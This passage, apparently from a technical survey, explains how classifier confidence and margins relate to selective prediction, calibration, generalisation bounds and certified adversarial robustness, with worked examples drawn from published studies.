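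With more classes, the best measure has to be found by experiment. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared all three on pretrained image classifiers, using 10,000 test images from each of two standard collections, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The three measures ranked the same predictions from each classifier, so accuracy could not distinguish between the measures. The comparison used AUGRC, which treats predictions as if they were accepted one at a time, from the most certain to the least, and gives an error more weight the earlier it comes. In a list of ten predictions, an error adds 0.095 if it comes first and 0.005 if it comes last, so a lower total means a better ranking.

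In the first four comparisons (two networks on two collections), each of the three measures won at least once. Establishing the winner was also laborious. Across ten comparisons, Kuboyama had to look up between 68% and 91% of the correct labels before the remaining ones could no longer change the result. Estimating the result from a random sample would require fewer labels but leave some doubt. There seems to be no general reason to prefer either margin or confidence for finding errors, so anyone who sets up human review would have to test both on their own classifier.

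### Accuracy by margin on disaster-related posts

Even raw scores that are not probabilities can separate safe predictions from risky ones. In *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts*, Jiang and Radenkovic (2026) sorted English posts into 11 categories, such as infrastructure damage, injured or dead people, and requests for help. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word and two-word phrase a weight for every category and adds up the weights. They trained it on 70,099 posts, and it correctly classified 82.8% of another 17,356.

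The top-two margin for each test post is the highest score minus the second-highest. The median margin was 1.26 for correct predictions and 0.32 for incorrect ones. Across five equal-sized groups of posts, ordered from smallest to largest margin, accuracy was 50.4%, 76.6%, 91.6%, 96.6% and 98.9%.

These figures are enough to work out what would happen if people reviewed the posts with the smallest margins. Two terms are useful here. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts without review, and selective error is the error rate among those accepted predictions:

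$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all predictions}}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{accepted and wrong}}{\text{accepted}}$$

| Posts sent to review | Coverage | Selective error | Share of all errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.2% | 0% |
| Lowest fifth by margin | 80% | 9.1% | 58% |
| Lowest two fifths | 60% | 4.3% | 85% |
| Lowest three fifths | 40% | 2.3% | 95% |
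| Lowest four fifths | 20% | 1.1% | 99% |

Reviewing the fifth of predictions with the smallest margins finds 58% of the errors, whereas reviewing a random fifth would have found 20%. Only 17.2% of the predictions were wrong, so a perfect ranking would have put every error in the lowest fifth. Instead, about 39 errors were in the fifth with the largest margins. Jiang and Radenkovic therefore treat the margin as a way to decide which posts people should look at first, and caution that it can't be used to tell whether any one prediction is right.

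The result is a limited guide to other systems. A support vector machine's scores are not probabilities, so the limits derived above do not apply to them. Platt scaling can convert the scores to probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to them, but Jiang and Radenkovic used only the order of the raw margins. The test posts also came from disasters represented in the training data, and the relation between margin and error rate may be weaker for a new disaster.

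The accuracy of each margin group is also an average over categories of very different sizes. About 59% of the posts have no humanitarian content, and the classifier handled this category well. It did much worse on posts about response efforts, labelling 72 of the 221 in the test set as not humanitarian. Accuracy among accepted posts could therefore be high even if the classifier missed many posts in a small category. Some errors may also come from the labels, since a post can describe both damage and an urgent need but the data set allows only one category.

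### Choosing a threshold

Every review threshold trades coverage against selective error. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for choosing one in 1970. Suppose that accepting a correct prediction costs nothing, accepting a wrong one costs 1, and sending a prediction to review costs $d$. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, accepting its prediction costs $1-p$ on average. Acceptance is then the cheaper choice when

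$$p \ge 1 - d$$

and review is cheaper when $p$ is lower. If an error costs five times as much as a review, for instance, $d$ is 0.2 and the threshold is a confidence of 0.80. The rule assumes that every review costs the same and always produces the right answer, which makes reviewing look simpler than it is.

With true probabilities, Chow's rule also gives the lowest selective error for its coverage. Accepting different predictions at the same coverage means replacing an accepted prediction with a less confident one that the rule sent to review, which raises the expected number of errors.

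The rule uses confidence, so a threshold on the top-two margin can only approximate the rule. For a strictly calibrated classifier with four classes and $d = 0.2$, the limits derived earlier show that a margin of at least 0.73 guarantees a chance of error of 20% or less, and a margin below 0.60 guarantees a chance above 20%. Between 0.60 and 0.73, the right decision depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other three classes, so a system that records only the margin will sometimes decide wrongly.

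### A detector of AI-written peer reviews

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, applied a threshold of 0.80. Their detector classifies peer reviews of scientific papers as human-written, human-written but polished by a language model, or entirely AI-written. It uses statistics of the wording and also compares a review's claims with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper, because different models tend to raise the same points. By default it picks the most probable class, even when the probabilities are, for example, 0.51 for AI-written and 0.48 for human-written. A false accusation can do a reviewer serious harm, so Duarte and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person.

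At a threshold of 0.80, the detector classified 79% of the reviews automatically (its coverage) and got 5.3% of those wrong (its selective error). Out of 1,000 reviews, it would classify 790, about 42 of them wrongly, and leave the other 210 for a person to check.

The threshold's value depends on how many errors the detector would make without it. The detector correctly identified 91% of AI-written reviews, 92% of polished ones and 64% of purely human ones. Weighted by class size, its overall accuracy is about 88%, which means roughly 123 errors per 1,000 reviews. The threshold would send 210 of every 1,000 predictions to human review, including about 81 of the 123 errors. Nearly two in five of those 210 predictions would be wrong, compared with about one in nineteen of those accepted.

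Duarte and colleagues describe the detector as well calibrated because its confidence averaged 0.91 on correct predictions and 0.72 on incorrect ones. This difference shows that confidence helps to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but an overconfident classifier could produce the same averages. Establishing calibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. The good result at 0.80 is more direct evidence that the threshold works, at least for reviews like those in the test set.

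The AI-written reviews in the detector's training data came from four language models. When Duarte and colleagues tested it on reviews from other models and other prompts, the share of AI-written reviews it identified fell from 91% to 65%. Calibration also depends on how common each class is. More than half of the reviews in the data were polished, and if polished reviews were much rarer elsewhere, a predicted probability of 0.80 for "polished" would probably be too high. Anyone using the detector in a new setting would need to measure the trade-off between coverage and accuracy again.

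### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Neural networks often have higher confidence than their accuracy justifies, partly because of how they are trained. Training usually minimises $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further by scaling up all its logits, which moves every $p_y$ closer to 1. This also raises confidence on new inputs, even if accuracy on them does not improve.

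*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to the problem. On images in 100 classes, ResNet had high accuracy but was overconfident. LeNet-5, a much smaller and older network, was well calibrated despite its low accuracy.

An overconfident network makes more errors than its margins imply. Suppose a two-class network is right 73% of the time on certain inputs. A calibrated network would have a logit gap of 1 on them and a probability margin of 0.46. If the network's logits are twice as large as they should be, its confidence is 0.88 and its margin is 0.76. The formula $(1-m)/2$ then gives an error rate of 12%, but the real rate is 27%. If only predictions with confidence below 0.80 went to human review, none of these would be reviewed.

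The remedy that Guo and colleagues proposed, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

One chooses the $T$ that minimizes the loss on labelled examples held out from training. A value above 1 lowers confidence. In the two-class example, $T = 2$ would restore the margin to 0.46 and the expected error to 27%. The predicted labels, and therefore the accuracy, stay the same.

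Temperature scaling therefore gives a threshold its intended meaning, but it has much less effect on the order of the predictions. *Knowing When to Answer* claims that scaling preserves the ranking by confidence and so has no effect on selective prediction. This is always true with two classes, because a prediction's scaled confidence then depends only on its original confidence and increases with it. Selective error at a given coverage stays the same, and only the threshold needed to reach that coverage changes.

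With more than two classes, rescaling the logits can change how predictions rank by confidence as well as by probability margin. For example, a ten-class network might classify two inputs, A and B. For A, the winning logit is 5.5 above each of the other nine, and the confidence is 0.96. For B, the winning logit is 3 above the second-highest and very far above the rest, and the confidence is 0.95. Rescaling with $T = 2$ lowers the confidence to 0.63 for A and 0.82 for B, so B now ranks above A. This improves the ranking only if the prediction for A is really more likely to be wrong.

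A single temperature also can't correct a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *Knowing When to Answer* instead multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each class's score before the softmax. This can reorder predictions much more freely, but it requires fitting many more numbers and can change the predicted labels.

If two inputs have the same logits but only one is classified correctly, no correction of the logits can separate them. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, are concerned with such cases because systems that automatically accept confident predictions let confident errors through unnoticed. Confidence compresses everything the network has computed about an image into one number. In one widely used network, the last layer receives 768 numbers per image. At any given image, small changes to these numbers affect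 confidence in only one direction of the 768-dimensional space and leave it the same in the other 767 independent directions. The same reasoning applies to the top-two margin, which is also a single number computed from the logits.

To recover some of the lost information, Shin and Kim discard the 512 directions in which these numbers vary most, because confidence already reflects most of what they contain. They compare the rest with the same data for training images that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. If the new image is far from its neighbours in that class, they treat the prediction as less reliable. They then combine this distance with confidence and rank the predictions again.

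The combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, across five networks and many kinds of altered or unusual images. The gains were largest for networks whose confidence was unreliable and for naturally unusual photographs. On two versions of the same network, however, the combination raised the chance of ranking a correct prediction above an incorrect one by only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Shin and Kim also report that, in large evaluations, none of several alternative scores computed from the logits consistently outperformed plain confidence. Plain confidence has thus remained hard to beat on ordinary and naturally unusual images, though the same is not true for deliberate attacks.

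### Margins on training data and errors on new data

The theorems about whole models began with a puzzle about boosting. A boosting algorithm trains many simple classifiers one after another, each focused on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. As more classifiers were added, the combined model's error on new data often kept falling, even after it classified every training example correctly. This was puzzling because each added classifier makes the combined model more complex, which might be expected to make it fit the training data too closely and do worse on new data.

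Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, explained this by looking at the votes. Let the true label $y$ be $-1$ or $+1$, and let $f(x)$ be the weighted average of the votes, with weights that sum to 1. Then $y f(x)$ is the correct class's share of the vote minus the wrong class's share, a true-class margin between −1 and 1. Further rounds of boosting can still increase the margins after every training example has a positive margin.

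Their theorem states that a voting classifier with large margins on most of its training examples will have a low error rate on new data, provided that there are enough examples. For a finite set $H$ of simple classifiers and $n$ training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $\theta > 0$:

$$P_{\text{new}}[y f(x) \le 0] \;\le\; P_{\text{train}}[y f(x) \le \theta] + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\ln n \,\ln|H|}{\theta^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}\right)$$

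The left side is the error rate on new data. The first term on the right is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. The second is an allowance for the training examples being only a sample, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Raising $\theta$ also shrinks the allowance, but it counts more training examples in the first term. Halving $\theta$ roughly doubles the allowance, and bringing it back down takes about four times as many examples.

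The bound does not depend on the number of classifiers that vote, which fits the observation that boosting could continue for many rounds without harm. The bound improves as long as the extra rounds increase the training margins.

Applying the same idea to neural networks requires normalising the margin, because rescaling the logits changes the margins but not the predicted labels. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 10 makes every logit margin ten times larger. In a bound with the plain margin in the denominator, the allowance would fall to a tenth of its value, although the network makes exactly the same errors. Repeated rescaling would shrink the allowance towards zero, and the bound would wrongly imply that any network with positive training margins has almost no error on new data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this reason for normalising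 the margin. Voting classifiers avoid the problem because their weights sum to 1.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divide the margin by a measure of the network's size, the spectral complexity $R$. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. $R$ is the product of these norms over all layers, multiplied by a correction factor that depends on how far the weights are from a chosen reference point. For networks with the usual non-linear steps between layers, their bound is

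$$P_{\text{new}}[\text{error}] \;\le\; P_{\text{train}}[m_{\text{true}} \le \gamma] + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\lVert X \rVert\, R \ln W}{\gamma\, n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin threshold on the logits, $\lVert X \rVert$ measures the overall size of the $n$ training inputs, $W$ is the width of the widest layer, and the tilde hides further logarithmic factors. With zero as the reference point, multiplying the last layer by 10 makes both $R$ and the margins ten times larger, so $R/\gamma$ stays the same.

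Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. A large network can memorise random labels, but doing so does not help it classify new images. The two networks had similar raw training margins, but after the margins were divided by spectral complexity, those of the network trained on random labels were clearly smaller. Large raw margins on training data are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

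The normalised margins also matched the difficulty of other tasks. They were much larger for handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, than for the photographs in ten classes. For photographs in 100 classes, they were about as small as for random labels in ten classes, and the network made many errors on new images from those 100 classes. During training, the weights kept growing but the normalised margins levelled off. Bartlett and colleagues used the bound for comparisons like these rather than to calculate an error rate, and bounds of this type are usually far above 100% for networks of realistic size.

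Even a much tighter bound would give no information about a particular prediction, because it limits the error rate over all new inputs from the same source as the training data. If the limit is 5%, the model might make a few errors on every kind of input, or it might get every example of one rare class wrong and nearly everything else right. The formula doesn't include the new input's margin, so the limit is the same for a margin of 0.02 as for 0.98, and a system can't use it to decide which predictions to review. Calibration does give the chance of error for a prediction, but it doesn't make that chance small. For example, a two-class model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

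### Bounds on errors under attack

More recent theorems extend these bounds to attacked inputs by replacing the margin with the lowest margin an attacker can produce. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, define this robust margin for a graph $G$ with correct class $y$ as

$$m_{\text{robust}}(G, y) = \min_{G'} \left( s_y(G') - \max_{c \neq y} s_c(G') \right)$$

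where $G'$ ranges over all the altered graphs that the attack permits. A positive robust margin means that the prediction is right and that no permitted attack can change it.

The bound for graph convolutional networks has the same structure as the bounds for ordinary inputs. The error rate under attack on new graphs is at most the share of training graphs with a robust margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus an allowance that shrinks as $\gamma$ and the number of training graphs grow. The attack changes the allowance very little. The main part of the allowance is proportional to $B$ without an attack and to $B + \epsilon$ with one, where $B$ limits the size of a graph's features and $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change them. An attacker who can change the features by a tenth of their maximum size therefore increases that part by 10%.

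The attacker in this theorem may also rewire the graph in any way, and this does not increase the allowance. Rewiring can still raise the bound by lowering the robust margins of the training graphs. If the attacker can push most of those margins below $\gamma$, the bound is close to 100% or higher. The theorem shows that, with enough training examples, a network that withstands the attack on its training graphs by a margin of at least $\gamma$ will also withstand it on most new graphs.

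This result is difficult to use to assess a real defence. Finding the exact minimum over all permitted graphs is usually impractical, and actual attacks give only an upper limit on it. The theorem also assumes that the items being classified are whole graphs independent of one another, such as separate molecules. In Cora-ML and Citeseer, the items are papers that cite each other within one graph, so they are not independent.

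Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, adjust the margin separately for each input. They consider attackers who paraphrase a sentence so that it keeps its meaning but receives a different label, for example when a system classifies financial news as positive or negative. The attack budget $\eta$ limits the change in meaning, as measured by one language model, while the classifier uses another. In their local approximation, a paraphrase within the budget can move the classifier's score by at most $\eta \sqrt{\Sigma(x)}$, where $\Sigma(x)$ measures how sensitive the score for sentence $x$ is to small changes in wording. The prediction can flip if its margin is smaller than this amount.

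The bounds are proved for a margin reduced by a penalty for the score's sensitivity to small changes in wording, $\sqrt{\Sigma(x)}$, so a prediction with a more sensitive score needs a larger margin to count as safe. For example, suppose two sentences both have scores 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the budget for changes in wording is 0.1. If $\sqrt{\Sigma(x)}$ is 3 for the first sentence, a paraphrase within the budget can move its score by at most 0.3, so the label is safe. If it is 8 for the second, a paraphrase can move the score by up to 0.8, which is enough to change the label.

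## Margin in the scores and distance to the decision boundary

In the paraphrase example, two sentences had the same margin but only one was safe, because the other's score was more sensitive to changes in wording. Likewise, an image or graph with a large score margin is hard to attack only if the scores change slowly as the input changes. How fast they change differs between networks, and even between inputs to the same network.

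### Boundary distance

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are tied. The boundary distance of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

$$d(x) = \min \{\, \lVert \delta \rVert : \text{the prediction at } x + \delta \text{ differs from the prediction at } x \,\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is its size, which researchers measure in several ways. The Euclidean size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, while the maximum size is the largest change to any one pixel. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each has a Euclidean size of 1 and a maximum size of 0.1, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

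An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can change the prediction only if $d(x) \le \epsilon$. Robust accuracy at that budget is therefore the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary. Like the top-two margin, boundary distance does not depend on the correct label, so a wrong prediction can be far from the boundary. Ding and colleagues instead measure the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which is zero for an input that the classifier gets wrong.

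For a linear classifier with two classes, the gap between the two scores for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x + b$, and the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, the input $(2, 1)$ has a gap of 10. The length of $w$ is 5, so the distance is 2.

A neural network has no such formula. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, but $n$ units can in principle be on or off in $2^n$ combinations, and the nearest piece of the boundary might belong to any of them. Exact methods use shortcuts to search these combinations, but *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that they still could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 units.

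Researchers usually run an attack instead. If it finds a change of size 0.6 that alters the label, the boundary is at most 0.6 away. The boundary may be much closer, since the attack could have missed a smaller change in another direction. Ding and colleagues shorten the change they find by repeatedly halving the interval in which the label flips, but this finds the boundary only along that direction. If the attack fails, the distance remains unknown, because a better attack might succeed.

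### From a score margin to a guaranteed distance

A guarantee that no attack can succeed needs a lower bound on the distance, and the score margin can provide one. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $g_j(x) = s_c(x) - s_j(x)$ its lead over a rival $j$. Suppose that this lead can change by at most $L_j$ for each unit of change in the input. Then

$$g_j(x + \delta) \;\ge\; g_j(x) - L_j \lVert \delta \rVert$$

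The right side stays positive as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is smaller than $g_j(x)/L_j$, so class $j$ can't overtake the winner before then. This has to hold for every rival, which gives

$$d(x) \;\ge\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j} \;\ge\; \frac{m_{\text{top}}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the largest of the $L_j$. Mathematicians call such a limit on the rate of change a Lipschitz constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, introduced lower bounds of this kind for individual inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof that also covers networks made of the on-off units described above. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still presents the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant as a basic robustness guarantee.

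An attacker can sometimes reach a lower-ranked class before the runner-up. If the winner leads the runner-up by 2 and that lead changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the runner-up can't win within a distance of 2. If a third class trails by 3 but its gap can change by 6 per unit, the guarantee against it extends only to a distance of 0.5.

The argument also works for graphs if each added or deleted link counts as one unit. If no single permitted change can lower the winner's lead over any rival by more than 0.3, an attacker needs at least four changes to overcome a margin of 1.

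Multiplying all the logits by ten has no effect on the guaranteed distance, because it raises the margin and the rate of change together:

$$m = 2,\quad L = 4: \qquad m/L = 0.5$$
$$m = 20,\quad L = 40: \qquad m/L = 0.5$$

The true distance also stays the same, since the rescaled network gives every input the same label as before.

$L$ is hard to find. One can multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change, which are the spectral norms in Bartlett and colleagues' bound. The result is valid everywhere but usually far too high, because a change that one layer stretches fully may be barely stretched by the next. For example, if each of ten layers could double a change but stretches changes near a given image by a factor of only 1.2, the product of the worst cases is 1,024, while the actual factor near that image is about 6. The guaranteed distance would then be less than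 a hundredth of what the actual factor would justify.

A local constant, which limits the rate of change only within some radius $R$ of the input, gives a better bound. The guarantee then extends to $m/L$ or $R$, whichever is smaller. Weng and colleagues estimate the local constant by computing gradients at random points near the input and inferring the steepest slope with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Their score, called CLEVER, is practical for large image networks. But a random sample can miss a steep region and make the estimated distance too long, so CLEVER does not guarantee that an input is safe.

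Even knowing $L$ exactly would not be enough to rank inputs by their distance to the decision boundary. Suppose that $L = 10$, input A has a margin of 4 and input B has a margin of 2. The guaranteed distances are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. The true distances could be 0.5 for A and 1 for B if the margin shrinks almost as fast as possible near A and slowly near B. B would then be harder to attack, despite its smaller margin.

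### Randomized smoothing

One way around the problem is to build a classifier whose rate of change has a known limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding random noise to the input. They take any classifier, run it on many noisy copies of the same image, and predict the class that it picks most often. The combined procedure is a new, smoothed classifier. No attack with a Euclidean size below

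$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. The share of noisy copies that the original classifier assigns to the winning class is $p_1$, and $p_2$ is the share for the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution is below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

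With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.90$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, the radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

If the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is $0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$. The gap between the shares is less than a quarter larger, at 0.98 instead of 0.80, but the radius is about four fifths larger.

These shares measure how often each label appears under noise, and they can differ greatly from softmax outputs. A network might give a clean image a confidence of 0.99 and still assign only 60% of its noisy copies to the same class. If the other 40% were all assigned to one other class, the radius would be about 0.13. Multiplying the original network's logits by ten would raise its confidence without changing any label, so the frequencies and the radius would stay the same.

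The formula also divides a margin by a rate of change. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's frequency can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of Euclidean distance. The gap between two such numbers can therefore change by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by $2/\sigma$ gives $R$. The noise limits the rate of change for any classifier, so the formula requires no knowledge of the network's layers.

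Cohen and colleagues estimate $p_1$ from 100,000 noisy copies. They use a lower limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and they assume that all remaining copies could go to a single rival. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on $p_1$ is about 0.99993, so the largest radius they can certify is $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a smoothed network with $\sigma = 0.25$ was 67% accurate, and 49% of its predictions were both correct and certified against changes of size 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of predictions were both correct and certified against changes of size 3. A change of size 1 could alter 100 pixels by about 25 brightness levels out of 255. Certifying one image took 110 seconds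 on 2019 hardware.

The certified radius is the largest that anyone can prove from the class frequencies alone. The boundary of a particular smoothed classifier may be farther away than that, so a small radius does not show that an attack would succeed.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, could identify images close to the decision boundary without adding noise to each image or attacking it. They call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller margin is also closer to the boundary. They proved that a network has this property if and only if, for every attack budget, some margin threshold perfectly separates the vulnerable inputs from the safe ones.

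No real network is likely to satisfy the condition perfectly, so they measured how close 32 image classifiers came to it. All had undergone some form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. Nineteen classified CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in 10 classes, and 13 classified CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each of 10,000 test images per data set, they used an attack designed to find the smallest change that alters the label. The resulting distances are upper bounds on the true distances, but the robust accuracy they implied differed from that measured by a standard set of strong attacks by an average of only 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

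They compared the two orderings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means that margin and distance put 87.5% of pairs in the same order. They then tested whether a small margin could identify vulnerable images. An image counted as vulnerable if the attack could change its label without altering any pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range.

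| Networks | Rank correlation | Chance that a vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a safe one | Safe images flagged when 95% of vulnerable ones are caught | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13% to 33% | 37% to 68% |
| DI0, on CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% | 41% |
| XU80, on CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% | 64% |
| All 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12% to 30% | 19% to 39% |

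The margin was a good guide to vulnerability for 30 of the 32 networks. It was much worse for DI0 and XU80, where a threshold that flagged 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged more than 80% of the safe ones. Yet XU80 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks, so a network can resist attacks well even when its margins are a poor guide to which inputs are vulnerable.

DI0 was trained with Ding and colleagues' method, which directly increases boundary distance, and XU80 with another method that has a similar aim. Such training may disrupt the relation between margin and distance, but two networks are too few to establish this. In a separate test with Euclidean distances, a network listed under the same method as DI0 had a correlation of 0.66, only slightly below the others.

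The last layer of these networks is linear, so distance to the boundary in the space of its input features has an exact formula, much like the one for a linear classifier. When Ngnawé and colleagues used this distance instead of the logit margin, the correlation for DI0 rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. Most of the mismatch must therefore arise in the earlier layers, which turn images into features. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margins work well when those layers roughly preserve distances near the boundary, apart from a common scale factor.

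The features of the two poorly behaved networks still contained useful information about boundary distance. The team trained a small additional network to predict that distance from the features, using 5,000 images whose distances they had already estimated. This raised the correlation to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80. For XU80, the share of safe images flagged fell from 83% to 33%.

Margin consistency also reduces the computation needed to estimate robust accuracy. One attacks a random sample of 500 test images, finds the logit margin that best separates the vulnerable images from the safe ones, and then counts the correct predictions in the whole test set with margins above that threshold. For most of the networks, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true value on average, with as few as 300 attacked images. It was inaccurate for DI0 and XU80.

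A vulnerable image may be classified correctly, because an image near the boundary could be on either side of it, and a wrong prediction far from the boundary would pass the test. The experiments also used ordinary test images, so they don't show that the margin still indicates distance when an attacker has shaped the input to have a large margin.

### What a changed label implies about the margin

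Another way to check whether a prediction is fragile is to make a harmless change to the image, such as rotating it slightly, and see whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, showed that such a flip places a limit on the original margin. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits. If the label flips, then

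$$m_{\text{top}} \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where $m_{\text{top}}$ is the margin in logits before the change and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the Euclidean size of $\Delta$. To see why, suppose that the winner's logit falls by $a$ and a rival's rises by $b$. The rival can overtake the winner only if $a + b$ is at least as large as the margin. For a given size $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, the sum $a + b$ is largest when $a = b$, and it then equals $\sqrt{2}$ times that size.

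A flip therefore implies that the margin was small relative to how far the logits moved. The margin was at most 1.41 if they moved by 1, but could have been as large as 14.1 if they moved by 10.

The inequality suggests that label flips may add little information beyond the margin. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They combined the share of changes that left the label the same with the average change in confidence, and used this consistency score to distinguish correct predictions from errors. Across 48 runs with convolutional networks, a correct prediction had a better consistency score than an error 82% of the time. Confidence alone ranked the correct prediction higher 88% of the time, and it required one pass through the network instead of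 seven.

They also compared correct and incorrect predictions with similar margins. Among these, the distance the logits had moved was barely better than guessing at finding errors (51.5% versus 50%). The harmless changes moved the logits of correct and incorrect predictions by about the same amount, so the predictions that flipped were mostly those that already had small margins.

The inequality can also certify predictions. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the logits of 1,000 separate images, and used the results to set a margin threshold for new images. The method limits the chance that an image's margin exceeds the threshold but its prediction still flips. With the limit at 5%, the threshold certified 23% of images across 84 runs, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and flipped. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for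 the rest. But the certified share varied from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on a collection of larger photographs. The certificate covers only these six changes, on images like those used to set the threshold, and does not protect against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

Consistency was more useful when something had already distorted the confidence. On images with added noise, it detected errors better than the margin did. It also distinguished clean images from attacked ones 83% of the time when the attacker could alter each pixel by up to 2/255. This fits the inequality, because a wrong prediction with a large margin can still flip if a small blur moves its logits far enough.

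### Minimum and average distance

Boundary distances also have to be summarised over many inputs, and the choice of summary can reverse a comparison. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found that ordinary training can increase the smallest boundary distance while reducing the average. Both quantities, which they call margins, are distances in the input space rather than gaps between scores. Their minimum treats the distance for a misclassified input as negative, while their average ignores the sign.

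An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one class has nine points at $(10, 1)$ and one at $(0, 1)$, and the other class is its mirror image through the origin. Two possible boundaries classify every point correctly.

| Boundary | Distance of the nine points | Distance of the tenth | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line $y = -\tfrac{4}{3}x$ | 8.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Line $y = 0$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

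Replacing the sloping line with the horizontal one moves the boundary slightly farther from the tenth point and much closer to the other nine. An attacker with a budget of 0.8 could change the label of one point in ten under the sloping line and none under the horizontal line. With a budget of 2, the attacker could still change only one under the sloping line, but all ten under the horizontal line.

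Wu and Yu first observed the effect in a linear classifier that separated handwritten zeros from ones, where they could calculate each image's distance to the decision boundary exactly. Earlier theory had shown that, on data like these, standard training gradually approaches the boundary with the largest possible minimum distance. The minimum rose as expected, but the average fell sharply at the start of training and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making errors on its training images. They then found the same pattern in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, using estimated distances. Wu and Yu don't claim that the minimum and the average always conflict, and on a sufficiently symmetrical data set they need not.

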